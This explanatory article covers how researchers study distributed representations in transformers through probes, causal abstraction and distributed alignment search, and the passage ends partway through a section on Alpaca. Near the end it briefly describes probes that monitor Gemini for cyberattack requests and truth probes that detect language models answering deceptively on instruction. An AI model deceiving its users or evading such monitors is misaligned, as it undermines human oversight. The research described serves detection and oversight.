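# How NLP and causal-abstraction researchers study distributed representations in transformers

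## What does it mean for a variable to be spread across neurons?

In a distributed representation, a neural network spreads one concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. A neuron here is a unit that holds a single number. Each layer of neurons computes its numbers from those of the layer before. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, holds a separate list of numbers at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word) in its input. This list is called the activation vector, and it has 768 entries in BERT, an early transformer.

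Researchers can record an activation vector exactly and overwrite any entry in it, but they can't tell what the network is computing just by looking at 768 numbers. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) train probes, which are classifiers that predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activation vector. Causal abstraction researchers, including Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard, write down a small algorithm with named variables, then change activations and observe the output to test whether the network implements that algorithm. Distributed representations make both approaches harder, because a variable may be spread across many neurons. The causal abstraction researchers hold that such a variable can still be a separable part of the computation, which a person can find and change without disturbing the rest.

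An activation vector is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space mixes neurons in fixed proportions, such as three parts of one to one part of another. A subspace is a set of directions (a line, a plane or something larger), and it need not line up with the axes.

### Local and distributed encodings

The distinction between local and distributed encodings goes back to the connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units in the 1980s. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called an encoding local if it gives each entity its own computing element. In a distributed encoding, each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in many patterns. The chapter appeared in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), the two volumes that set out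 the connectionist programme.

The chapter's main argument for sharing units is generalisation. A network might learn that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections that lead out of its chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, the adjustment also makes the network more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. A local encoding needs an extra mechanism to generalise this way. Patterns with no overlap would keep unrelated facts from interfering with each other, but they would also prevent this generalisation. Hinton and colleagues still expected codes to be "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with separate modules for, say, the agent of a sentence and the thing acted on, and distributed patterns inside each module.

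A variable spread across several neurons can still be assigned its own separate set of neurons, as long as no other variable uses them. Such an assignment is called a localist alignment. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with a small hand-built network. The network takes two pairs of inputs and decides whether the two inputs in each pair are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One neuron computes x1 − x2 and another computes x2 − x1, and each outputs zero in place of a negative number. The two neurons hold the same value exactly when x1 equals x2, so the variable "the first pair is equal" needs both. No other variable uses these neurons, so a localist alignment is possible. Networks trained by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tend to reuse neurons across variables, and then a localist alignment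 may not exist.

### A two-neuron network for logical AND

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains the problem using a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes logical AND, so its output should be true only if both inputs are true.

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. V1 copies the first input, V2 copies the second, and the output is true if V1 and V2 are both true. When researchers use an algorithm like this to describe what a network computes, they call it a high-level causal model. It is causal because it also specifies what the output would be if someone set V1 to another value.

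The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden neurons:

h1 = cos 20° · x1 − sin 20° · x2

h2 = sin 20° · x1 + cos 20° · x2

It outputs true if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. With cos 20° ≈ 0.94 and sin 20° ≈ 0.34, the four possible inputs give these values:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.8 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
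| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 | true |

The network gets all four answers right, but many different algorithms would give the same answers, so the outputs alone don't show how it computes them. To examine its internals, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, but set one internal part to the value it takes on another input, the source. Then they make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

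With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm's V1 changes from false to true while V2 stays true, so the output becomes true. Intervening on h1, the natural candidate for V1 in the network, does not produce the same result. Replacing the base's h1 of −0.34 with the source's 0.60 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network's output is false.

Using (1, 0) as the source shows why. Its first input is also 1, so the algorithm treats the two sources alike, but its h1 is 0.94 and the swap gives +0.08, which counts as true. The neuron h1 also depends slightly on the second input (through the term −0.34 · x2), so the swap carries over some information about the source's second input along with its first.

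Each of the four inputs can serve as base and as source, which makes 16 pairs. Matching V1 to h1 gives the algorithm's answer in 15 of the 16, or about 94%. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Matching V2 to h2 gives the same IIA. The score is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm's answer is "false" for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that always outputs "false" would score 75%. Swapping V1 should change the output in only four pairs, and swapping h1 gives the correct output in three of them.

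Now rotate the hidden state, the point (h1, h2), by −20°, which gives two new coordinates:

y1 = 0.94 · h1 + 0.34 · h2

y2 = −0.34 · h1 + 0.94 · h2

The network's weights rotated the input by 20° and this rotation reverses that, so y1 equals x1 and y2 equals x2. We can now repeat the failed experiment in the new coordinates. The base's hidden state becomes (0, 1) and the source's becomes (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The output is +0.08, which means true, as the algorithm requires. The network now matches the algorithm on all 16 pairs. This must happen because the swap always produces the hidden state the network would have for the source's first input and the base's second, and the network's output is correct for all four inputs.

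The successful swap raised neuron h1 by 0.94 and neuron h2 by 0.34. So V1 is a direction in the space of the two neurons, V2 is the direction at right angles to it, and both neurons contribute to each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier failure came from an arbitrary choice of axes, and they credit Paul Smolensky with proposing in 1986 that a change of axes can expose the structure of a distributed code. The example is simpler than real networks in that its hidden layer is linear, so a rotation can undo the weights exactly, and the right rotation can be read from the weights. In a trained transformer the rotation has to be learned, and the paper introduces distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it.

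### Causal abstraction as a relation

The 16 comparisons are instances of a general relation. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, x for an input and i for an intervention. Let τ translate values in the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Then H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every x and every i that the translation covers,

τ( L[i](x) ) = H[τ(i)]( τ(x) )

where the square brackets mean "with this intervention in force". One can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate first and intervene on the algorithm, and both routes must end in the same place. A single failing pair refutes the exact relation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues think perfect abstraction unlikely for networks trained on complex real tasks, and they use IIA as a measure of how nearly it holds.

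The relation always depends on how one matches variables to parts of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard split this matching into two steps. The first re-describes the activations in an invertible way, such as by the rotation above. The second gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of the new coordinates. They propose that a system implements an algorithm if and only if both steps can succeed, given some suitable class of permitted re-descriptions. An invertible re-description keeps all the information, so after a swap in the new coordinates, one can convert back to neuron values and let the rest of the network run.

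Recent papers use the same scheme with different names. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls the invertible function an alignment map. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls an abstraction local if it ties high-level variables to disjoint sets of low-level variables, and distributed if it does not have this restriction.

### Three hypotheses about encoding

How elaborate the re-description must be depends on how networks encode things, and researchers have entertained three hypotheses.

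The simplest view is that each variable has its own neurons. If so, a researcher only has to find the right neurons, without having to re-describe them. The AND network is a counterexample, though an artificial one.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations. The standard example, repeated in *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026), is gender, where the step from "queen" to "king" should be roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". In the AND network, such steps are exactly parallel, since changing x1 from 0 to 1 moves the hidden state by (0.94, 0.34) whatever x2 is. Yang and colleagues measure the angle between such steps during training and find that real networks seldom reach exact parallelism. In one image network the agreement levelled off well short of it, so linearity in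 practice is a matter of degree, even where the hypothesis is broadly right.

The remaining possibility is a non-linear encoding. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) mentions schemes in which an angle on a circle or the magnitude of a vector encodes the value. Circular encodings are easier to handle because a circle lies in a plane, so a two-dimensional subspace can hold the whole variable. "Onion" codes, which researchers have found in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, are harder. In these codes, the direction of a vector encodes which symbol appeared, and its order of magnitude encodes the position. If the same symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can put them on separate axes.

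### Modular features

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) try to define separable parts without choosing among these hypotheses. They call a set of features modular if an invertible re-description of the network gives access to them and interventions on them obey two rules. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting the same feature twice must give the same result as making only the later setting.

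The rotated coordinates y1 and y2 obey both rules, as do the neurons h1 and h2. A mixture of the two descriptions does not, because the order of the changes matters. Starting from the hidden state (0, 0), setting y1 to 1 and then h1 to 0 gives (0, 0.34), while the reverse order gives (0.94, 0.34). Operations like "flip this bit" break the other rule, since flipping twice restores the original value. One of the paper's examples of a well-behaved set is the digits of an integer. Changing the tens digit leaves the others as they were, so one variable contains many modular features.

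The definition is permissive, as the example of h1 and h2 suggests. It covers single neurons, directions at right angles to each other, and attention heads (the components of a transformer that move information between tokens). Modularity alone is therefore weak evidence of which parts matter. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat claims about which parts matter as empirical hypotheses about each network, which experiments such as interchange interventions can refute.

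The framework does not assume linearity, so that it doesn't rule out real structure in advance. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, rotations will be enough, but where it fails, as with onion representations, a non-linear re-description can still recover the features.

This freedom creates a problem, which Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate with a circuit that compares two pairs. The readable algorithm checks whether the first pair is equal, checks whether the second pair is equal, and then compares the two results. Their circuit also checks the first pair, but it computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs, so no part of it computes whether the second pair is equal. However, the first check and the final answer together determine whether the second pair is equal, so an invertible conversion can re-describe the circuit as implementing the readable algorithm.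 Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether anyone should want to describe it that way. A rotation could not have produced this result, because whether two bits agree is not a linear function of the bits, so the restriction that the 2025 definition drops would have ruled it out.

### Neither single neurons nor an indivisible whole

In the AND network, h1 rises with the first input and falls with the second, while h2 rises with both. Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they help represent more than one concept. The rotation finds a variable for the first input, and that variable passes every test. Someone who accepted only single neurons as parts would have to conclude that the network has no such variable.

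An opposing view is that a distributed code may have no exact parts. Smolensky, in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), described concepts as patterns over many units, with each unit in many patterns, much as Geiger and his co-authors do. But he held that the interactions between these patterns can usually be described only approximately, and that a complete and precise account exists only at the level of the units. He rejected the idea that connectionist models merely implement symbolic programs, and wrote that such an outcome would be a "genuine defeat" for the research programme. Two years earlier, by contrast, Hinton and colleagues had presented distributed representations as one way of implementing more abstract schemes, though they warned that those schemes might capture only the coarse features of the underlying mechanism.

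Smolensky was writing about models of human intuition, but if his view also holds for transformers, IIA should stay below 100% in any coordinates, at least for complex tasks. The AND network was built to have a precise account in terms of concepts, so it shows only that such an account is possible for a distributed code. In trained networks, a high score in rotated coordinates is evidence for a separable variable, subject to checks on how the rotation was chosen. A low score is harder to interpret. There may be no such variable, or the researcher may have proposed the wrong algorithm, looked in the wrong layer, or used a rotation when the encoding is not linear.

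## What can a probe show about a distributed representation?

To train a probe, a researcher needs a trained network and labelled inputs, but no hypothesis about the algorithm the network runs. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers* and gave its parts a common notation. The original model f maps an input x to an output, for example a film review to a sentiment label. At layer l it produces an activation vector, f_l(x). The researcher freezes f and runs it on a second dataset, the probing dataset, which labels each input with a property z such as part of speech. The researcher then trains a probe g to predict z from f_l(x) and measures its performance, usually its accuracy, on new examples.

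The simplest probe is linear. It computes w · f_l(x) + b, where w holds one weight for every neuron, and compares the result with a threshold. A linear probe therefore measures activations along a direction in activation space. Because that direction can combine many neurons (all 768 in BERT), probing has never required each concept to have its own neuron.

In the AND network of the previous section, a probe with weights 0.94 and 0.34 and a threshold of 0.5 recovers the first input exactly. A probe that reads only h1, with a threshold of 0.3, does equally well, because h1 is at least 0.60 when the first input is true and never above zero when it is false. But swapping h1 failed for one of the 16 pairs, so a perfectly accurate probe can use a direction other than the one that carries the variable.

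### Baselines and random networks

The meaning of a probe's score, such as Belinkov's example of 87.8, depends on the labels. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) probed BERT for several properties. Always guessing the most common label would score 86% on the paper's named-entity labels (person, place and so on) but only 11% on its labels for grammatical dependencies. A score of 87.8 would therefore be poor for named entities and excellent for dependencies.

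A probe may score far above chance even when training contributed little to the result. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) took ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers on top of word embeddings (one fixed vector per word), and replaced the weights above the trained embeddings with random matrices. A part-of-speech probe still scored 95.7%, compared with 97.8% on the first trained layer, so training those layers added about two points. The score on the embeddings alone was 91.3%. Random layers, like trained ones, mix information about neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe can use that information.

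Researchers can address this by reporting several comparisons. Belinkov lists majority guessing, word embeddings and randomised networks as lower baselines. For an upper bound, researchers can use human performance or a model trained directly on the probing task.

### Probes that memorise

A probe has parameters of its own, so it may learn the labels by heart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, and every occurrence of the word kept that tag whatever its context. A probe can learn such a control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

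selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

and measured it for several probes on ELMo's first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points more accurate on the meaningless one. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help with both tasks.

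If that explanation is right, control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, which is a weakness in the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after finding that its prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences.

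### How strong should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest probe available. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T, and H(T | R) is what remains of it once the activations R are known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected prediction loss (its cross-entropy) can never be below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the probe found the structure or merely learned the task.

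Pimentel and colleagues drew the awkward conclusion from their definition that BERT's vectors contain as much information about a property as the sentence itself. They can't contain more because BERT computes them from the sentence, and they don't contain less because two different sentences almost never produce identical vectors. In the paper's practical estimates for part of speech, BERT's vectors beat a baseline that used only the word itself in just five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, the vectors beat the baseline in every language, but by at most 12%.

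Mutual information is limited as a measure of distributed representations because it ignores format. Rotating the activations, or applying any other invertible transformation to them, leaves mutual information unchanged, so it can't distinguish a variable with its own direction from one scrambled across the whole space. In the AND network, a non-linear probe, but not a linear one, could read from the two neurons whether the inputs differ, although the network never computes this.

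As a compromise, Voita and Titov measure how much effort the probe needs. Suppose a sender has the activation vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. The description length is the fewest bits the sender can use to transmit the labels, including the bits that describe the probe. If the labels follow a clear pattern in the activations, a small probe is enough and the message is short. Another method trains the probe on a small portion of the data, uses it to encode the labels in the next portion, and repeats. This gives a shorter description length when the probe learns from few examples.

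On ELMo's embeddings, a large probe scored higher on a control task with random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), which would suggest that the embeddings encode random labels better than grammar. Description length, which is shorter when labels are easier to extract, was 163 kilobits for parts of speech and 267 for the control task. On the first recurrent layer, the gap widened to 85 against 470. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embeddings. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of them, but description length was never shorter for that task.

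Description length is the more useful measure for testing whether a variable has a simple, separable form. (Researchers have since had the same dispute about complexity over alignment maps.) But the network may not use a property, even one that is very easy to extract.

### Information the network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can detect a property that was useless during training. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a control dataset in which both main verbs in every pair were in the past tense, so encoding tense could not help. They then probed the trained networks for tense on ordinary sentences. With chance at 50%, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy on one recurrent network, compared with 82.9% when the same type of network was trained on an equally large sample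 with mixed tenses.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started out random, the two scores fell to about 63% and 64%, still above chance and nearly equal. In another experiment, with artificial strings, the network only had to compare first letters, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

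### Removing a property

Control datasets require retraining the network. To find out what an existing model uses, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model predicted words. Their method, amnesic probing, trains a linear probe for the property, projects the activations onto the probe's null space, and trains a new probe on the result. They repeated these steps until no probe beat majority guessing by more than one percentage point.

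Any large change to the activations could hurt the model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. Word prediction was 94% accurate before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
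| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT with about 84% accuracy, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, though six data points were unlikely to reveal one. BERT may still use phrase boundaries, because its accuracy did fall when the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed the boundaries from middle layers.

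The large drops at the top of the table are harder to interpret, because removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for dependencies and for the 45 tags. It also tested a gentler method, which uses the average activation for each label to find and remove one direction per label. Removing 45 directions this way lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 65%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it by less than half a percentage point. BERT's word prediction therefore does depend on part of speech, but much of the original drop came from removing other information along with it.

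*LEACE* (2023), which introduced another precise removal method, found that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, although probes decode it best in earlier layers. A property can therefore have its largest effect in a layer other than the one where it is easiest to decode.

### Changing a property

Two years before amnesic probing, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) had reached a more favourable conclusion about probes. The researchers studied a recurrent language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences with other nouns between subject and verb. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the model's activations. Just after the subject, they computed how the activations would have to change to bring the probe's prediction closer to the correct answer, made a small change in that direction, and let the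 model continue. The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. This shows that later steps respond to the direction the probe found, but not that the model could have improved unaided, since the experimenters supplied the correct answer.

The two studies can both be right, because a probe can find a feature whether or not the model uses it. Belinkov presents their conclusions as contrary, but their interventions also differed. Elazar and colleagues deleted a property, while Giulianelli and colleagues moved it towards another value, which is closer to an interchange intervention.

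In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared methods that delete a property with methods that set it to a new value, using subject–verb agreement in BERT. They trained separate probes to measure how fully each method changed the subject's number and how little it disturbed the number of a nearby noun. At every layer, the methods that set a new value did better, although no method was reliable at all layers. Because these measurements rely on probes, they carry some of the uncertainty about what a probe detects.

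### What probes support, and how researchers use them now

Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation "seem difficult to make". With proper controls, probes support relative claims, for example that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Claims about which properties the model uses require an intervention. Probes can also detect only properties that researchers have chosen and labeled in advance.

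Some uses of probes require only that the information be decodable. Google DeepMind runs probes on Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probes add almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes perform about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Whether Gemini itself uses the direction hardly matters for such a monitor, as long as the probe keeps working on new inputs. This is difficult to achieve, and probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones until the team redesigned them.

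Other work has found a gap between what a probe can decode and what a model outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) had three language models produce 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. A linear probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on the models' output probabilities, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

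Probes for truth and deception show how easily a probe can detect the wrong property. When a model answers honestly, what is true and what the model will say coincide, so a probe trained only on honest answers can't distinguish them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested truth probes on models giving false answers and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Probes trained only on compliant answers scored near zero, ranking almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive answers scored 1.000, so information about the truth was present even when the models answered falsely.

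Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which intermediate states from a model's written reasoning will let the model answer correctly when copied into another run. States from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, trains a control probe on the shuffled labels, and subtracts its score from the original probe's. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

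Researchers increasingly also check probes by intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few features out of thousands. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, then by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

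Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. These results come from one probe in one model, and the autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly. Still, earlier work had shown that this probe's direction as a whole affects behaviour, yet most of the features best aligned with it had little influence on the answer.

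## How does distributed alignment search find a variable, and what has it found?

An interchange intervention tests a proposed match between a variable and part of a network, but researchers first have to find a match worth testing. In 2021, Atticus Geiger and three co-authors published a method that searched by brute force, trying one set of neurons after another, and always gave each variable its own separate set. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to remove both limits.

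There are too many sets of neurons to test them all by brute force. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and testing them all at roughly a second each would take 19 years. For 32 neurons out of BERT's 768, the estimate is 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. Researchers could therefore test only a small sample, and a failure might mean only that they had missed the right set. If the network has no localist alignment, as in the AND network, searching over sets of neurons can't succeed.

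DAS searches over rotations instead of sets of neurons. A rotation can change by a fraction of a degree, so gradient descent can improve it gradually, whereas a set of neurons can only change by a whole neuron at a time. The search took about 8 minutes in the first experiment below and about 18 in the second.

### The method step by step

1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Write down a high-level causal model. Choose a layer (and, in a transformer, a token) to intervene on, and the number of dimensions to give each variable.
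3. Sample a base input and one or more source inputs. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if the chosen variables had their values from the sources. This output is the label.
4. Run the network on all these inputs and rotate the activation vectors at the chosen place. Overwrite the base's coordinates for each variable with those from the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
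5. Compare the network's output with the label, adjust the rotation to bring them closer, and return to step 3.

Step 4 replaces the base's activation vector with

h* = R⁻¹( P₀ R h(b) + P₁ R h(s₁) + … + Pₖ R h(sₖ) )

Here h(b) is the activation vector for the base, h(s₁) is the vector for the first source, and R is the rotation. P₁ keeps the rotated coordinates that belong to the first variable and sets the rest to zero, and P₂ to Pₖ do the same for the other variables. P₀ keeps the coordinates that belong to no variable. Each coordinate belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the sum is a complete vector with the variables' values from the sources and everything else from the base. R⁻¹ then converts it back to neuron values. In the AND network, R was the rotation by −20°, P₁ kept y1, and P₀ kept y2.

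Training looks for the rotation that minimises

Σ CE( network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the matching swap )

where the sum runs over the sampled inputs and CE is the cross-entropy loss. When the algorithm gives a definite answer, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that answer. It is 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. IIA itself would be a poor training signal, because it only counts right and wrong answers, and a tiny change in the rotation usually leaves that count the same.

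DAS trains only the rotation and keeps it orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths and angles. Unlike a probe, DAS learns from what the rest of the network does after a swap.

A full rotation is expensive for large vectors. For 512 neurons it has about 260,000 parameters, but a variable that occupies two dimensions needs only two directions, or about 1,000 parameters. Many researchers now learn only those directions, and use the formula

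h* = h(b) + R( Rᵀh(s) − Rᵀh(b) )

where R now has one column per direction and Rᵀh gives the coordinates of h along them. The swap moves the base to the source's position along these directions and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this low-rank form to compare how models handle sentence structure in several languages.

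### An equality variable in a small network

The first experiment used a small feed-forward network, which is simpler than a transformer. The network was trained on hierarchical equality, the same task that the hand-built equality network solves. Given four objects, w, x, y and z, it had to compute whether (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is true for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, and false for A, B, C, C. Each object was a random vector, and the trained network answered perfectly even for objects that were not in its training data.

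Geiger and his co-authors compared three algorithms. The first has an equality variable for each pair, the second has one only for the first pair, and the third stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. All three solve the task, but they predict different results when a variable's value is swapped between inputs. Suppose the base is A, B, C, C and the source is D, D, E, F. The first pair is unequal in the base and equal in the source, so replacing the base's value of "the first pair is equal" with the source's value should change the answer from false to true.

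The table gives the highest IIA for each algorithm in the network's first layer. With balanced labels, guessing would score about 0.50.

| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Brute force | Nearest localist alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The brute-force search tried blocks of neighbouring neurons. The nearest localist alignment comes from rounding the learned rotation until each coordinate is a single neuron. Both did much worse than DAS at finding the equalities, and no method found a variable for the identity of the first object.

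The search reached the perfect score with eight dimensions for each equality, which together fill the 16-neuron layer, but two dimensions each were enough for 0.97, and one each for 0.88. In the second layer, IIA for both equalities was at most 0.67, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine them.

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used for training. In *PLOT*, a paper about speeding up the search, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) repeated the experiment with new networks. DAS averaged 0.997 over ten runs on swaps it had not trained on. It scored above 0.99 both on swaps that should change the variable and on swaps that should leave it unchanged.

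### Testing whether a variable splits

A subspace that appears to encode whether w and x are equal might instead store their identities side by side. Swapping it would also swap whether they are equal, so IIA would be just as high. Geiger and his co-authors tested for this by running DAS again inside the subspace it had found. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one to find the identity of the first object in half of the subspace's dimensions.

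The second search reached an IIA of 0.51, about the same as guessing. The network's first layer therefore seems to encode whether the pair is equal without keeping the objects in a separable form. The search can only find identities that a rotation can separate, so the layer could still encode the objects non-linearly.

The same test gave a different result for BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it in a single word. If someone is in a taxi, they are in a car, because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "they are not playing instruments" entails "they are not playing sitars", but not the other way round. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, and it reverses the word relation if they do.

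Geiger and colleagues trained BERT until it solved the task perfectly. They then searched the activation vector of one token, a special marker that BERT uses to make its final classification. A rotation of all the tokens would have had about 15 billion parameters. At layer 9 of 12, with 256 dimensions for each variable, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while the nearest localist alignment scored 0.51.

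The second search split the "entailment" subspace into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Geiger and his co-authors concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" containing two words, which later layers could compare, although the first result alone had suggested that BERT computed the entailment relation between them. They ran the splitting test only at layer 9, so BERT may represent the relation itself in later layers.

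Both subspaces passed the original test perfectly, but only the equality variable was as abstract as its name suggested. The splitting test is useful because it can reveal this difference, but researchers have to guess which simpler variables the one they found might contain.

### Learning the size of the subspace

Researchers using DAS have to choose the number of dimensions themselves, by trying several values. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how models keep track of people's pronouns, still lists this manual search as a drawback. Trying every possible number of dimensions for a vector with 1,024 entries would take 1,024 training runs.

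Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, turned the size into something that gradient descent can learn. Their version, Boundless DAS, lines up the rotated coordinates and gives each variable a stretch of them between two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Coordinate number i then has the weight

m(i) = sigmoid( (i − b₁)/β ) · sigmoid( (b₂ − i)/β )

where sigmoid is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight sets how much of the coordinate comes from the source, and the remainder comes from the base. With boundaries at 100 and 200 and β = 10, coordinate 150 takes 99% of its value from the source, coordinate 195 takes 62%, and coordinate 220 takes 12%. These partial swaps let training move the boundaries gradually. As training proceeds, β shrinks and the edges sharpen, and for the final evaluation every weight becomes 0 or 1.

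### Price brackets in Alpaca

Wu and his co-authors applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes if an item's price fell between two given amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time without training on the task.

The study compared four algorithms. The first stores whether the price is above the lower bound. The second stores that result and whether the price is below the upper bound. The third stores the midpoint of the bracket, and the fourth stores the bracket itself; both use the stored value to reach the answer.

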